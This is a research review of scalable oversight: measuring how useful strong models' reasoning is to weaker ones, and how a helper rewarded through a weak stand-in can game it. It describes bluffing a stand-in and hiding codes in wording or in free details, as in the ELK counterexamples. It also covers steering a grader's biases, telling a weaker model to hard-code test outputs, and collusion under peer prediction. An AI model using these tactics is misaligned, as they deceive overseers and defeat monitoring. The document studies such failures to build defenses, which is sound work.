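Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces by having 12 openly available reasoning models each attempt 7,033 problems once. The problems came from MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the LSAT (logic questions from the American law school admission test). The main weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers calculated transfer utility from traces that reached the correct answer.

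The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 81% accuracy but ranked 11th out of 12 on first-order utility, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 58% and ranked second. Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy and first-order utility had a rank correlation of −0.39, which the paper interprets as a trade-off between solving problems and leaving reasoning that weaker models can use.

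The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than this figure suggests. The reported 95% interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, reflects the sampling of traces but not the choice of these 12 models. Part of the correlation also comes from combining the datasets, because the strong models averaged higher accuracy but lower first-order utility on MATH (83% and 45%) than on GPQA (50% and 55%). Within each dataset, the correlations calculated from the published scores are only about −0.25 for MATH, −0.13 for GPQA and −0.06 for the LSAT, and with 12 models none is distinguishable from zero. Kimi-K2-Thinking also had both the highest first-order utility and the third-highest accuracy.

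The choice of problems may also affect the results. The paper's main text limits the measurement to problems that all the strong models solved, but its appendix describes using every problem that the model being scored solved. Under the appendix's rule, a less accurate model would be scored on easier problems, which would make its traces look more useful. The safer conclusion is that accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful a model's reasoning is to a weaker one.

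The rankings of strong models are fairly stable across recipients and datasets. Rankings from Phi-3-Mini and the small Llama had an average correlation of 0.90, and those from recipients with up to 70 billion parameters also agreed well with Phi-3-Mini's (0.74 to 0.93). Rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.81. An experimenter can therefore use a small weak model to compare strong models without greatly changing their order.

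### Length, leaks and copying

Longer traces tended to be more useful, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and first-order utility. To see whether length explained the ranking, Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of each score that length could predict. What remained had a correlation of 0.73 with the original scores over all combinations, but only 0.41 within MATH and 0.44 within GPQA, so length explains much of the ranking within those two datasets. This doesn't make the measure wrong, since longer traces may help more because they spell out more steps.

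The control for leaked answers counts only prefixes that end before the correct answer first appears in a trace. The answer first appeared at a median of 87–89% of the way through, but in 10–16% of traces it appeared in the first half. Model rankings with and without the leaked portions correlated at 0.87 on MATH, 0.92 on the LSAT and 0.61 on GPQA. The overall leader, Kimi-K2-Thinking, changed most, falling from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Its high scores came partly from stating answers early. The leak detectors make mistakes, so some leaks probably remain.

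Another check used traces that ended in a wrong answer. If weak models only copied, the strong models whose correct traces helped them most should also have the wrong traces that misled them most. Weak models scored an average of 33 points lower with wrong traces, but the strong models still ranked in a similar order of usefulness, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81. Weak models were more likely to reach the right answer from a wrong trace if it came from a generally useful model, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

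### Can a weak model check what it can continue?

A weak model that can finish a solution might still be unable to find a mistake in it. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models read complete traces and judge whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong traces were strong models' failed attempts at problems that most of those models got wrong. Others started out correct, but Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error that changed the answer.

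The table shows how strongly first-order utility correlated with Phi-3-Mini's performance as a monitor. Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed mistakes.

| Dataset and errors | Precision | Precision, allowing for length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, inserted | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| MATH, natural | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LSAT, inserted | 0.82 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
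| LSAT, natural | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPQA, inserted | 0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPQA, natural | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

On MATH, models with more useful traces were also easier to check. On the LSAT with inserted errors, the monitor raised fewer false alarms about these models but caught no more of their mistakes. Transfer utility therefore predicted completeness but not soundness in this test, as those terms are used in prover–verifier games.

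On GPQA, the apparent link with precision disappears after controlling for length. Averaged over right and wrong traces, Phi-3-Mini's verdicts were correct only 54–57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 79–87% on MATH. A reader can check a line of arithmetic or logic using what is on the page, but a step in a science problem may depend on a fact that the weak model doesn't know. Stating that fact in the trace helps the weak model continue but doesn't let it check whether the fact is true.

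The measure is limited by the monitor as well as the subject, because it predicts successful checking only when the monitor can check that kind of step. The 1-billion-parameter Llama judged MATH traces no better than chance, and when errors were inserted, it performed worse overall on the traces with higher transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues also point out that a correlation doesn't show that training a model for higher transfer utility would make it easier to monitor.

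### Earlier ways to measure an explanation

Researchers had already encountered leaked answers when studying the explanations of much smaller models. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how well an explanation lets an observer predict a model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. This tests whether the observer understands the model, not the subject. They used a small language model instead of a person as the observer.

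The observer makes three predictions for each question. One uses only the question, another only the explanation, and the last uses both. If the explanation is enough by itself, it counts as leaking. The *gain* is the observer's accuracy with both minus its accuracy with only the question, and the final score gives equal weight to the two groups:

score = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on the others)

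Suppose 85 of 100 explanations leak and produce a gain of 35 points, while the other 15 mislead the observer and produce a loss of 10. The ordinary average is a gain of about 28 points, but the adjusted score is 12.5. The adjustment also made a large difference in practice, on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Two systems' explanations let the observer predict 93.7% and 93.9% of answers, but their adjusted scores were −15.8 and 0.6.

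Pruthi and colleagues pointed out a weakness of equal weighting. Suppose 99 of 100 explanations merely state the answer, raising the observer's accuracy from 60% to 100%, and the other has no effect. The score is (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 points, higher than the 14.7 that explanations written by people scored on the commonsense questions Hase and colleagues used. If all 100 explanations leak the answer, the score is undefined.

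Pruthi and colleagues prevent explanations from leaking the answer by removing them before the test. One student trains on a teacher model's answers with explanations, another trains on the answers alone, and both then predict the teacher's answers to new questions without any explanations. To test this design, they made empty explanations that encoded the answer, marking the first tenth of the words in a positive review and the next tenth in a negative one. An observer who could see these marks during the test would get a perfect score. But a student trained on 1,000 reviews with the marks scored 82.8%, compared with 91.5% for one trained without them.

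The size of the benefit depends on the student and on how many examples it has trained on. Human-made marks raised one student's accuracy by 6 points after 600 training reviews, but by only 2.9 after 1,200. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of student. Their method is hard to apply to people, who can't study thousands of examples. When 30 people each read 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's answers to 20 more, their results did not differ significantly between real explanations and random marks.

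Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to written explanations and correct answers. A 65-billion-parameter teacher explained ten examples, and a 7-billion-parameter student read them before answering new questions alone. The student scored 61.6%, compared with 59% when the examples had no explanations. When the examples came with the student's own explanations instead, its score fell as the number of examples grew. The teacher's explanations thus contained something the student could reuse, but the benefit was small.

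These researchers also had to prevent the teacher from leaking answers to the questions it did explain. A full explanation of a grade-school mathematics problem ends in the answer, so they let the teacher show only the first step. That makes copying harder but also excludes any useful insight that comes later in the solution.

### Which measures could serve as a reward?

A measure that works for comparing existing models can fail once a helper is trained to raise it. The table lists the easiest way to raise each measure without giving real help.

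| Measure | Easiest way to raise it |
|---|---|
| Uplift on the same problem | State the answer |
| First-order transfer utility | State the answer in the first sentence |
| Second-order transfer utility | State the answer at a different point in each trace |
| Leakage-adjusted score | Point to the answer without naming it |
| Readers' ratings of explanations | State the answer |
| Success on new problems without help | Teach habits that suit the test, such as favouring the most common answer |

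First-order transfer utility is close to the reward that Lee and colleagues gave a strong model when a weaker one could finish its solution. Averaged over many cuts, that reward is the weak model's average accuracy over the part of the solution where the cuts fall. It needs a leak check for the same reason as uplift. Second-order utility can't serve as a reward for a single trace, because it describes how first successes are spread over many traces. It also ignores every trace on which the weak model fails, so a strong model could score high while rarely helping.

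Hase and colleagues did train on a version of their measure. For each explanation, the reward was

α × P(answer | question and explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer | explanation)

where each P is the observer's probability for the model's answer and α sets the balance between the two terms. One of their training methods reduced leaks on the commonsense questions from 86% to 75% of explanations for one model. The adjusted score rose in three of the four tests of that method and fell in the other, and only one of the rises was statistically significant. A second method, based on reinforcement learning, was unstable and sometimes made the score worse.

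A stronger helper could probably exploit this reward. An explanation that says only "the second option" gives the answer to anyone who can see the question but reveals very little to an observer who sees only the explanation, so it would incur almost no penalty despite containing no reasoning. Asking readers to rate explanations would be no safer, because the crowdworker ratings that Hase and colleagues collected depended most on whether the explanation gave away the answer.

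Success on new problems is the hardest of these measures to fake, because the answer to one problem doesn't help with the next. Pruthi and colleagues suggest training a model to write explanations that raise this score, but they didn't try it. The training would take a lot of work, because the experimenter has to teach a student and then test it on many problems to produce one reward. It would also be hard to tell which of several explanations had helped.

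An experimenter who knows the answers can also use uplift, split by whether the helper was right, to guide a reward. A proper scoring rule applied to the stand-in's belief already covers both the cases where the helper was right and those where it was wrong. A helper trained this way can still leak the answer, so the experimenter needs to keep at least one measure out of training. Success on new problems is a good choice, because testing it occasionally takes far less work than computing a reward for every output.

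## What can go wrong when a strong model is rewarded through a weaker one?

Training reinforces whatever earns reward, and a helper can earn reward without really helping. The table lists four ways it can do this and when each one works.

| What goes wrong | When it pays the helper |
|---|---|
| The helper exploits the stand-in's errors | A wrong answer that the stand-in accepts is easier to produce than a right one |
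| The helper and stand-in share a code that people can't read | The stand-in can decode it, and it carries useful information that plain wording wouldn't |
| The helper adapts to one stand-in's quirks | One stand-in sets the reward throughout training, and suiting it is easier than being clear to readers in general |
| The final grader's biases pass through to the helper | The grader favours some answers for reasons other than quality, and the helper can steer the stand-in towards them |

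### Misleading the stand-in

Suppose a helper gets a reward of 1 whenever the stand-in accepts its answer. The stand-in accepts 90% of correct answers, 20% of honest mistakes and 50% of bluffs, which are wrong answers written to persuade. If the helper can solve 90% of the problems, honest attempts earn 0.83 on average and bluffs earn 0.50. If it can solve only 30%, honest attempts earn 0.41, so bluffing earns more reward. Exploitation should therefore begin on the problems the helper finds hardest, which people will often find hard to check too.

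If the reward also depends on whether the answer is correct, the strong model gains nothing by bluffing, but this works only on problems with known answers. Without that check, the strong model can end up like the prover that was trained only to be convincing and learned to satisfy its verifier with mostly wrong answers.

The same thing can happen to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a model on rewards that imitate human approval made evaluators approve its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often but barely made the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted also rose, by about 24 points on reading questions and 18 points on programs. An evaluator's error rate before the model is trained is therefore a poor guide to their error rate afterwards.

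### What is true and what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which the evaluator can't see the facts that matter. A model called the predictor forecasts what a set of cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so that the picture looks fine whatever happens. The predictor may represent the tampering internally, but its forecast of the picture doesn't reveal it. The problem is how to train another model, called the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions truthfully.

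Suppose the cameras are monitoring a diamond. The experimenter can train the reporter only on cases that people understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of these cases. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's internal state represents. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a *human simulator* as a reporter that takes only the observations from the predictor and infers the rest as a person would.

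| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The labels do not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Training may even favour the human simulator, if predicting what a person would believe takes less computation than translating the predictor's unfamiliar concepts. A similar problem arises when a helper's reward depends on what a human-like stand-in believes.

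### Rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's state, because the human simulator gives the same answer in both rows of the table. But the center's *ELK prize results* explains how a reporter could earn this reward without being truthful, by using the state as a source of random numbers and describing an imaginary world chosen at random from all those that fit the video.

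A more promising strategy is to reward the reporter for giving *useful* information. The experimenter trains a second AI to do a task using the reporter's answers, and rewards the reporter when the second AI does well. In the most common version, the second AI guesses the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. In other versions, it forecasts later observations, tampers with sensors, or protects them from tampering. This strategy also rewards a model for helping another model, but here the hope is that the reward will make it honest.

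The strategy is most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power, because this favours information in a form that is easy to use. Suppose the predictor's state is 60 bits long, and the reporter scrambles those bits to produce 60 yes-or-no answers about an imaginary world. The answers contain everything about the state, and an AI with unlimited computing power could recover the state by running the reporter on all 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) possibilities. A limited AI can't do this, so the scrambled answers are useless to it, whereas it could immediately use a plain statement that somebody has taken the diamond.

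Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a version that puts a *knowledge bottleneck* inside the predictor. One part of the system watches the first half of a video and builds a model of what is happening. Another part predicts the second half, but it can get information from that model only by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. A reporter that gives only the answers a person would believe leaves out whatever else the model contains, so the predictions are worse than with a direct translator, which loses less information. The argument therefore requires training videos that nobody could predict well with human understanding alone.

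The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, which is meant to keep its language natural. But the bottleneck may still fail, because the predicting part could request a description of the raw video and work everything out again from that, in which case a human simulator would serve just as well. The bottleneck might also make the system less accurate than an ordinary predictor, giving developers a reason not to use it. The loss of accuracy may be small if a short summary in human terms is enough for good predictions.

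### Information hidden in the wording

The first counterexample is *steganography*, hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. If there are eight equally natural ways to word an answer, the choice between them carries three bits. Twenty answers carry 60 bits, enough to pass on the whole state in the earlier example. The reporter could give people the answers they would believe anyway and pass everything else to the second AI through its phrasing. Limiting the second AI's computing power doesn't help, because the two models only need a fixed convention, and decoding it takes almost no computation.

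A reporter can also hide information in its answers to questions that people can't settle. If the honest answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time, an honest reply carries about 0.47 bits on average. An answer that the reporter chooses freely can carry a full bit, so a reward for information would favour it over the honest answer. The Alignment Research Center considers both channels almost always available, and it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that these channels defeat.

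The better proposals combined two fixes. One removes information that isn't part of the meaning, by rewriting the answers or by asking only questions with a few possible replies. The other requires the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. If one answer is that the diamond is on its pedestal, another can't be that the pedestal is empty. Inventing 60 answers that fit together is much harder than inventing them separately, and recovering a message from them may be harder still. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested penalising long, unpredictable or unnatural answers. This should discourage arbitrary variation if hidden messages make answers less predictable than the truth would. They agreed that the penalty doesn't solve the general problem.

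### Information hidden in free details

These fixes do not rule out the harder counterexample, in which the reporter describes a complete and consistent world that fits the video but chooses the details that the video leaves open so as to convey information. For example, no observation of the diamond constrains what is happening on the far side of the moon, so the reporter can describe it in any way without contradicting itself.

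The experimenter could refuse to ask about the moon. But if somebody might have tampered with the cameras, many facts about the room can't be determined from the video either, including whether there was any tampering. The reporter could then use its answer to that question, the most important one, as part of the code. It would say "yes" or "no" depending on which answer helps the second AI decode the message, regardless of what happened.

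The Alignment Research Center says this counterexample adds a substantive pessimistic assumption, because nobody has shown that a model could encode information this way efficiently. It still gave prizes to the proposals that only this counterexample defeats. The argument shows that a reward for usefulness doesn't guarantee honesty, but it gives little evidence of how likely a hidden code is in practice.

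### Do models develop hidden codes?

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system very similar to the version in which the second AI guesses the predictor's activations. One model, the verbaliser, receives a Claude model's activations at one point in a text and describes them in English. Another, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from the description alone. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer. Both models start as copies of the Claude model, though the reconstructor keeps only its earlier layers, and both change during training, which should make it easier for them to develop a shared code.

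In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on readable summaries written by Claude, then used a penalty for drift to keep the verbaliser's writing close to that style. After these changes, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow during training. There was therefore little sign of a code hidden in the wording, but the researchers think one would probably appear if they trained for long enough.

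Their test can't rule out a code carried by the claims themselves, because a paraphrase preserves every claim, true or false. The descriptions contained many false claims. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such a claim may still help the reconstructor identify the kind of text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, therefore argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations, not that the description is true. Removing true claims harmed the reconstructions more than removing false ones, so the reward favours truth to some extent. But removing false claims related to the text also did more harm than removing unrelated false claims.

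Descriptions can also become more useful to the reconstructor but less useful to people. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained similar systems on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 steps. During the first 100 steps, the descriptions improved on every test of usefulness. After that, they became less informative about when a book was written and how the model was solving a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that matter more for reconstruction had replaced details that matter to people.

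Research on reasoning models gives mixed evidence about codes. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports three cases in which training pressure on a model's written reasoning led the model to encode it. This is one of the clearest signs that ordinary training methods can produce a code. By contrast, *NEST* (2026) describes an evaluation of ten models on 28 ciphers, which found that they could reason accurately only in trivial ones. That is weak reassurance, because passing a hint to a partner is much easier than carrying out a whole chain of reasoning in cipher.

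A helper can use a code only if the stand-in can read it. If both models learn during training, they can develop a code together. If the experimenter freezes the stand-in, the helper has to find signals the stand-in already responds to. Freezing makes an invented code less likely, but it gives the helper a fixed set of quirks to learn.

### Suiting one reader

Adapting to a quirk differs from exploiting an error, because the stand-in may end up with the right answer. Suppose the stand-in often drops minus signs. The strong model could learn to write "check your signs" under every draft, which would help the stand-in a lot and teach anyone else almost nothing. The strong model would be rewarded for this habit just as it would for real insight into each problem.

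The consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained seem to have adapted to their judge in this way. The debaters hardly did, perhaps because an opponent can point out a weak argument even when the judge favors it.

### Biases in the final grade

In the loop with A and B, B gets no reward for praising a wrong draft. One might hope that B will instead learn to understand the weaker model, A, and explain things well.

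Unlike a model whose reward depends on an evaluator's approval, B has no reason to care about A's opinion of it. But B may still praise every draft if it can't tell right ones from wrong ones, because endorsing them all may earn it the most reward. A helper that cares about A can also earn the same reward as one that has learned to predict and steer it.

What B learns also depends on the grader. Suppose the grader adds 0.3 to the score of any answer that agrees with the user's opinion. A's draft is worth 0.5 and doesn't agree with the user.

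| B's comment | True quality of A's new answer | Grader's score | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a factual mistake | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Advises A to agree with the user | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

B learns to make A flatter the user. The flattery is now in A's answer to the user instead of B's comments on A's work, so someone who checked those comments only for praise would miss it. Subtracting the draft's score from the revision's removes any bonus that both share, but not one that B's advice adds to the revision.

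If the grader is a fixed set of tests for a program, the strong model could tell the weaker model to return the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. This is a little harder than cheating directly, because the suggestion appears in the strong model's comments and the weaker model has to act on it. The weaker model may refuse if it recognises the trick, but the weaker it is, the less likely it is to do so, and the strong model can present the trick as an ordinary correction.

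Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims in a model's descriptions by using a language model as a grader. It rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false. When they added the reward only for a final 50 steps, the descriptions' checkable claims became much more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

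### Changing the stand-in

A simple way to check for quirks is to measure uplift with a stand-in that wasn't used in training. If B's comments raise the original stand-in's accuracy by 30 points but a new one's by only 8, most of the benefit depends on the original stand-in. Some helpers, such as the teacher that Ma and colleagues trained, have passed such tests.

Using several stand-ins during training reduces B's incentive to use tricks that work on only one of them. If B's comment goes to one of five stand-ins at random, such a trick earns on average a fifth of what it would earn if it worked on all five. The protection therefore depends on how different the stand-ins' weaknesses are. Different models often make the same mistakes, as the verifiers in Weaver did. A new stand-in of the same type could also share the blind spot it is supposed to reveal. No choice of stand-ins protects against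 a biased final grader, because B would get the same bonus from the grader's bias with any of them.

### Paraphrasing and consistency checks

An experimenter can break a code in the wording by having another model paraphrase the helper's output before the stand-in reads it. In the earlier example, this removes the 60 bits carried by the choice of phrasing. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work that found paraphrasing and monitoring effective for detecting obfuscated reasoning. *NEST* also reports that Roger trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning and found no encoded reasoning. *NEST* counts this as further weak evidence that current models don't rely on such codes.

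*note taking without hidden messages* proposes a stricter rule for two models that leave each other notes. The rule penalizes a model for any passage that the other model, or its own earlier version, would have been unlikely to write. A new convention could then spread only if both models happened to move towards it. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the penalty might also discourage useful but unfamiliar explanations.

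Neither method affects a code in the content, so the experimenter also needs to check that claims are consistent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring points in the text, though they don't treat repetition as proof. Consistency checks make it harder to invent claims, but they can't expose a falsehood that is consistent with the other claims. A human simulator would pass them easily, because its answers all come from one coherent picture of a room with the diamond still in it.

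### Peer prediction

Another reply is to stop asking the weak model whether an answer is right. *Peer prediction* comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to design rules under which people do best by being honest. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several strong models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A weak model, the *expert*, predicts one participant's answer (the target) before and after reading another's (the source). The source earns

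log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where each P is the expert's probability. Every participant takes both roles, and its score is its average reward as a source. Nobody needs ground truth.

Suppose the target correctly answers 168 to the library problem. The expert at first gives that answer a probability of 0.10.

| Source's answer | Expert's new probability | Source's reward |
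|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0 |
| A plausible solution that ends in 126 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The reward penalises misleading answers and gives nothing for empty ones. The expert has its own score, based on the logarithmic rule, and maximises it by reporting its actual probabilities.

When all the models have the same prior beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Models with different prior beliefs could gain from lies tailored to a particular expert. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same varied population. This gives a theoretical reason for using several stand-ins.

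To test the reward, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

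In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguished models told to be honest from models told to deceive. Direct judging became worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction got better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. With peer prediction, the expert never has to decide who is right, a decision in which a persuasive liar can fool a weak judge. That could explain why the method still works across a large gap, but not why it improves, which the researchers describe as surprising. The largest participants in this test had 27 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the trend holds for much more capable models.

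The training also took place under favourable conditions. Only one of the four copies of Llama that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive, so honest answers were usually the best guide to what the others would say. The training had little effect on models that had not first been made deceptive, so the result is better evidence that the training can repair dishonesty than that it can make an honest model more useful.

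The main weakness is collusion, which Qiu and colleagues leave largely to future research. If the other participants also answer 126, a source that answers 126 makes their answers easier to predict and earns a positive reward. This could happen without the models conspiring, because similar training could give them the same misconception. They could also all behave as human simulators, each saying that the diamond is still there and helping the expert predict the other answers. They could all earn more by reporting honestly, because honest reports contain more information, but a model that began telling the truth alone might earn less.

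## Does help that works on a weaker model also work on people?

A developer who trains a helper on a stand-in assumes that whatever helps the stand-in will also help a person. The training doesn't check this, because the reward depends only on the stand-in. If people need a different kind of help, the helper won't learn to give it.

It is plausible that help that works on a weaker model also works on people, because the two share some limits. Both lose track of long arguments and make more mistakes when a solution skips steps, so a solution that gives every step in order should suit both. Small models also learned from text that people wrote, so human-like explanations may be the easiest for them to follow.

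Weak models and people also have other limits that differ. A model can read a solution almost instantly and doesn't get bored, whereas a person who reads 240 words a minute gets through only 180 words in 45 seconds. Expanding a solution from 150 words to 400 might therefore help the model but leave the person without enough time to finish reading. Even small models have been trained on text about thousands of theorems, drugs and programming libraries, so a weak model may also be able to use facts that the person it replaces never learned. The hint "use Vieta's formulas" could be all the model needs to solve a problem, but it wouldn't help someone who has never heard of them.

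### The 45-second test

Kirchner and colleagues tested the assumption directly by giving 75 paid contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The solutions came from the starting model, from the model trained only for correctness (after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps), and from the helpful prover after each round of checkability training. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each source, worked for at most four hours, and was never told which judgements were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements, or more than 200 per person.

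Contractors could reliably judge the starting model's solutions. They became slower and less accurate when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems that model often got wrong. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover's solutions, contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds of training, and by the end they judged them about as well as the starting model's. Training against a small verifier therefore seems to have kept the solutions readable for people while the prover got better at mathematics.

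The verifier lacked ability, whereas the contractors mainly lacked time, since most adults could check a grade-school problem if they had ten minutes. The experiment therefore shows that people can quickly check solutions that a small model can check, but not that they could check work that would otherwise be too hard for them however long they had, which is what the method is for.

The choice of problems may also have affected the comparison. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues left out about a third of the problems because the sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. If they did this separately for each model, a more accurate model would lose more of its easy problems, and people would judge it on harder ones. That could exaggerate how unreadable the correctness-only model became, but it could not easily explain the improvement with the helpful prover, which also became more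 accurate from round to round.

The wrong solutions in this test were all honest mistakes. The evidence on deceptive solutions comes from an earlier pilot study with only 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution. They detected most of the sneaky prover's early errors but became less accurate in later rounds, so the tricks that fooled the verifier seemed to work on people too. However, the contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning can't explain the decline, since it would have made people more accurate, but fatigue could. So it's still unclear whether people can resist deception after this kind of training.

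### Fact-checking with different kinds of help

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of AI help make people better at checking facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and used labels from high-quality raters as the ground truth. Their AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim in the sentence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as final, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

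The assistant's verdicts were correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human verdicts. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers used these sentences to test whether an assistant could help people who were already more accurate than it was.

They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, split by whether the assistant's verdict was right. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the group that worked alone.

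| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse |
| The same, with confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
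| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations with search results raised overall accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. The full output helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, even though raters had read several warnings that it might mislead them. Part of the advantage of quotations may come from how the researchers split the sentences. An assistant can find accurate evidence and still reach the wrong verdict, and a rater who sees only that evidence can reach the right one.

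The best kind of help depends on how often the assistant is right. Compared with working alone, quotations added 8 points when the assistant was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. The full output added about 15 points when the assistant was right. For illustration, we assume it subtracted 15 points when the assistant was wrong.

| Share of sentences the assistant gets right | Average gain from quotations | Average gain from the full output |
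|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.8 points | 3 points |
| 90% | 7.5 points | 12 points |

A helper trained on questions it can mostly answer would learn to give verdicts. People would then get verdicts on the hardest questions too, where they do the most harm. Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help worked better than quotations when the assistant was more confident.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round of experiments with the same pool of raters, those working alone got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the 280 difficult sentences, and the full output with confidence made raters less accurate. A frozen stand-in doesn't improve with practice, so a helper trained on it could keep giving advice that no longer helps people.

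Jain and colleagues didn't give the same help to a small model, so their study can't show whether a stand-in would have predicted these results. A stand-in that readily accepts verdicts would probably have favoured the full output.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

The same data show that people and models can differ in which questions they find difficult. The figures below for the more confident group are calculated from the published totals. The human figures use the majority verdict of several raters working alone.

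| | AI confidence above 62% (1,638 sentences) | AI confidence 62% or lower (280 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 92% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People | 82% correct | 71.3% correct |

The AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points between the two groups, while people's fell by 11. Grouping sentences by the AI's confidence is bound to separate out the ones it finds hard, so the table exaggerates the general difference. Sentences that people were unsure about might show the opposite pattern. The AI was also the stronger party here, not a stand-in for people. Still, if people and the AI had found the same sentences hard, people would have done worse than the AI in both groups.

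Jain and colleagues used this difference by keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and asking people otherwise. That raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people also saw quotations. The gains might be smaller elsewhere, because they chose the 62% confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, and some of the people who saw quotations had already practised in earlier experiments.

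Developers training a helper have a problem if the stand-in makes different mistakes than people do. For example, if the stand-in struggles with long divisions and people struggle with unfamiliar words, the helper will learn to explain the divisions. It may even use unfamiliar words to do so, because training doesn't penalize them.

### Critiques and debates in front of people

Earlier studies show that models can help human judges, but few trained a helper on a model and then tested it on people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques of summaries helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Bowman and colleagues found that people answered exam and reading questions better with a chat assistant, and took this as further evidence that models can help people with hard tasks.

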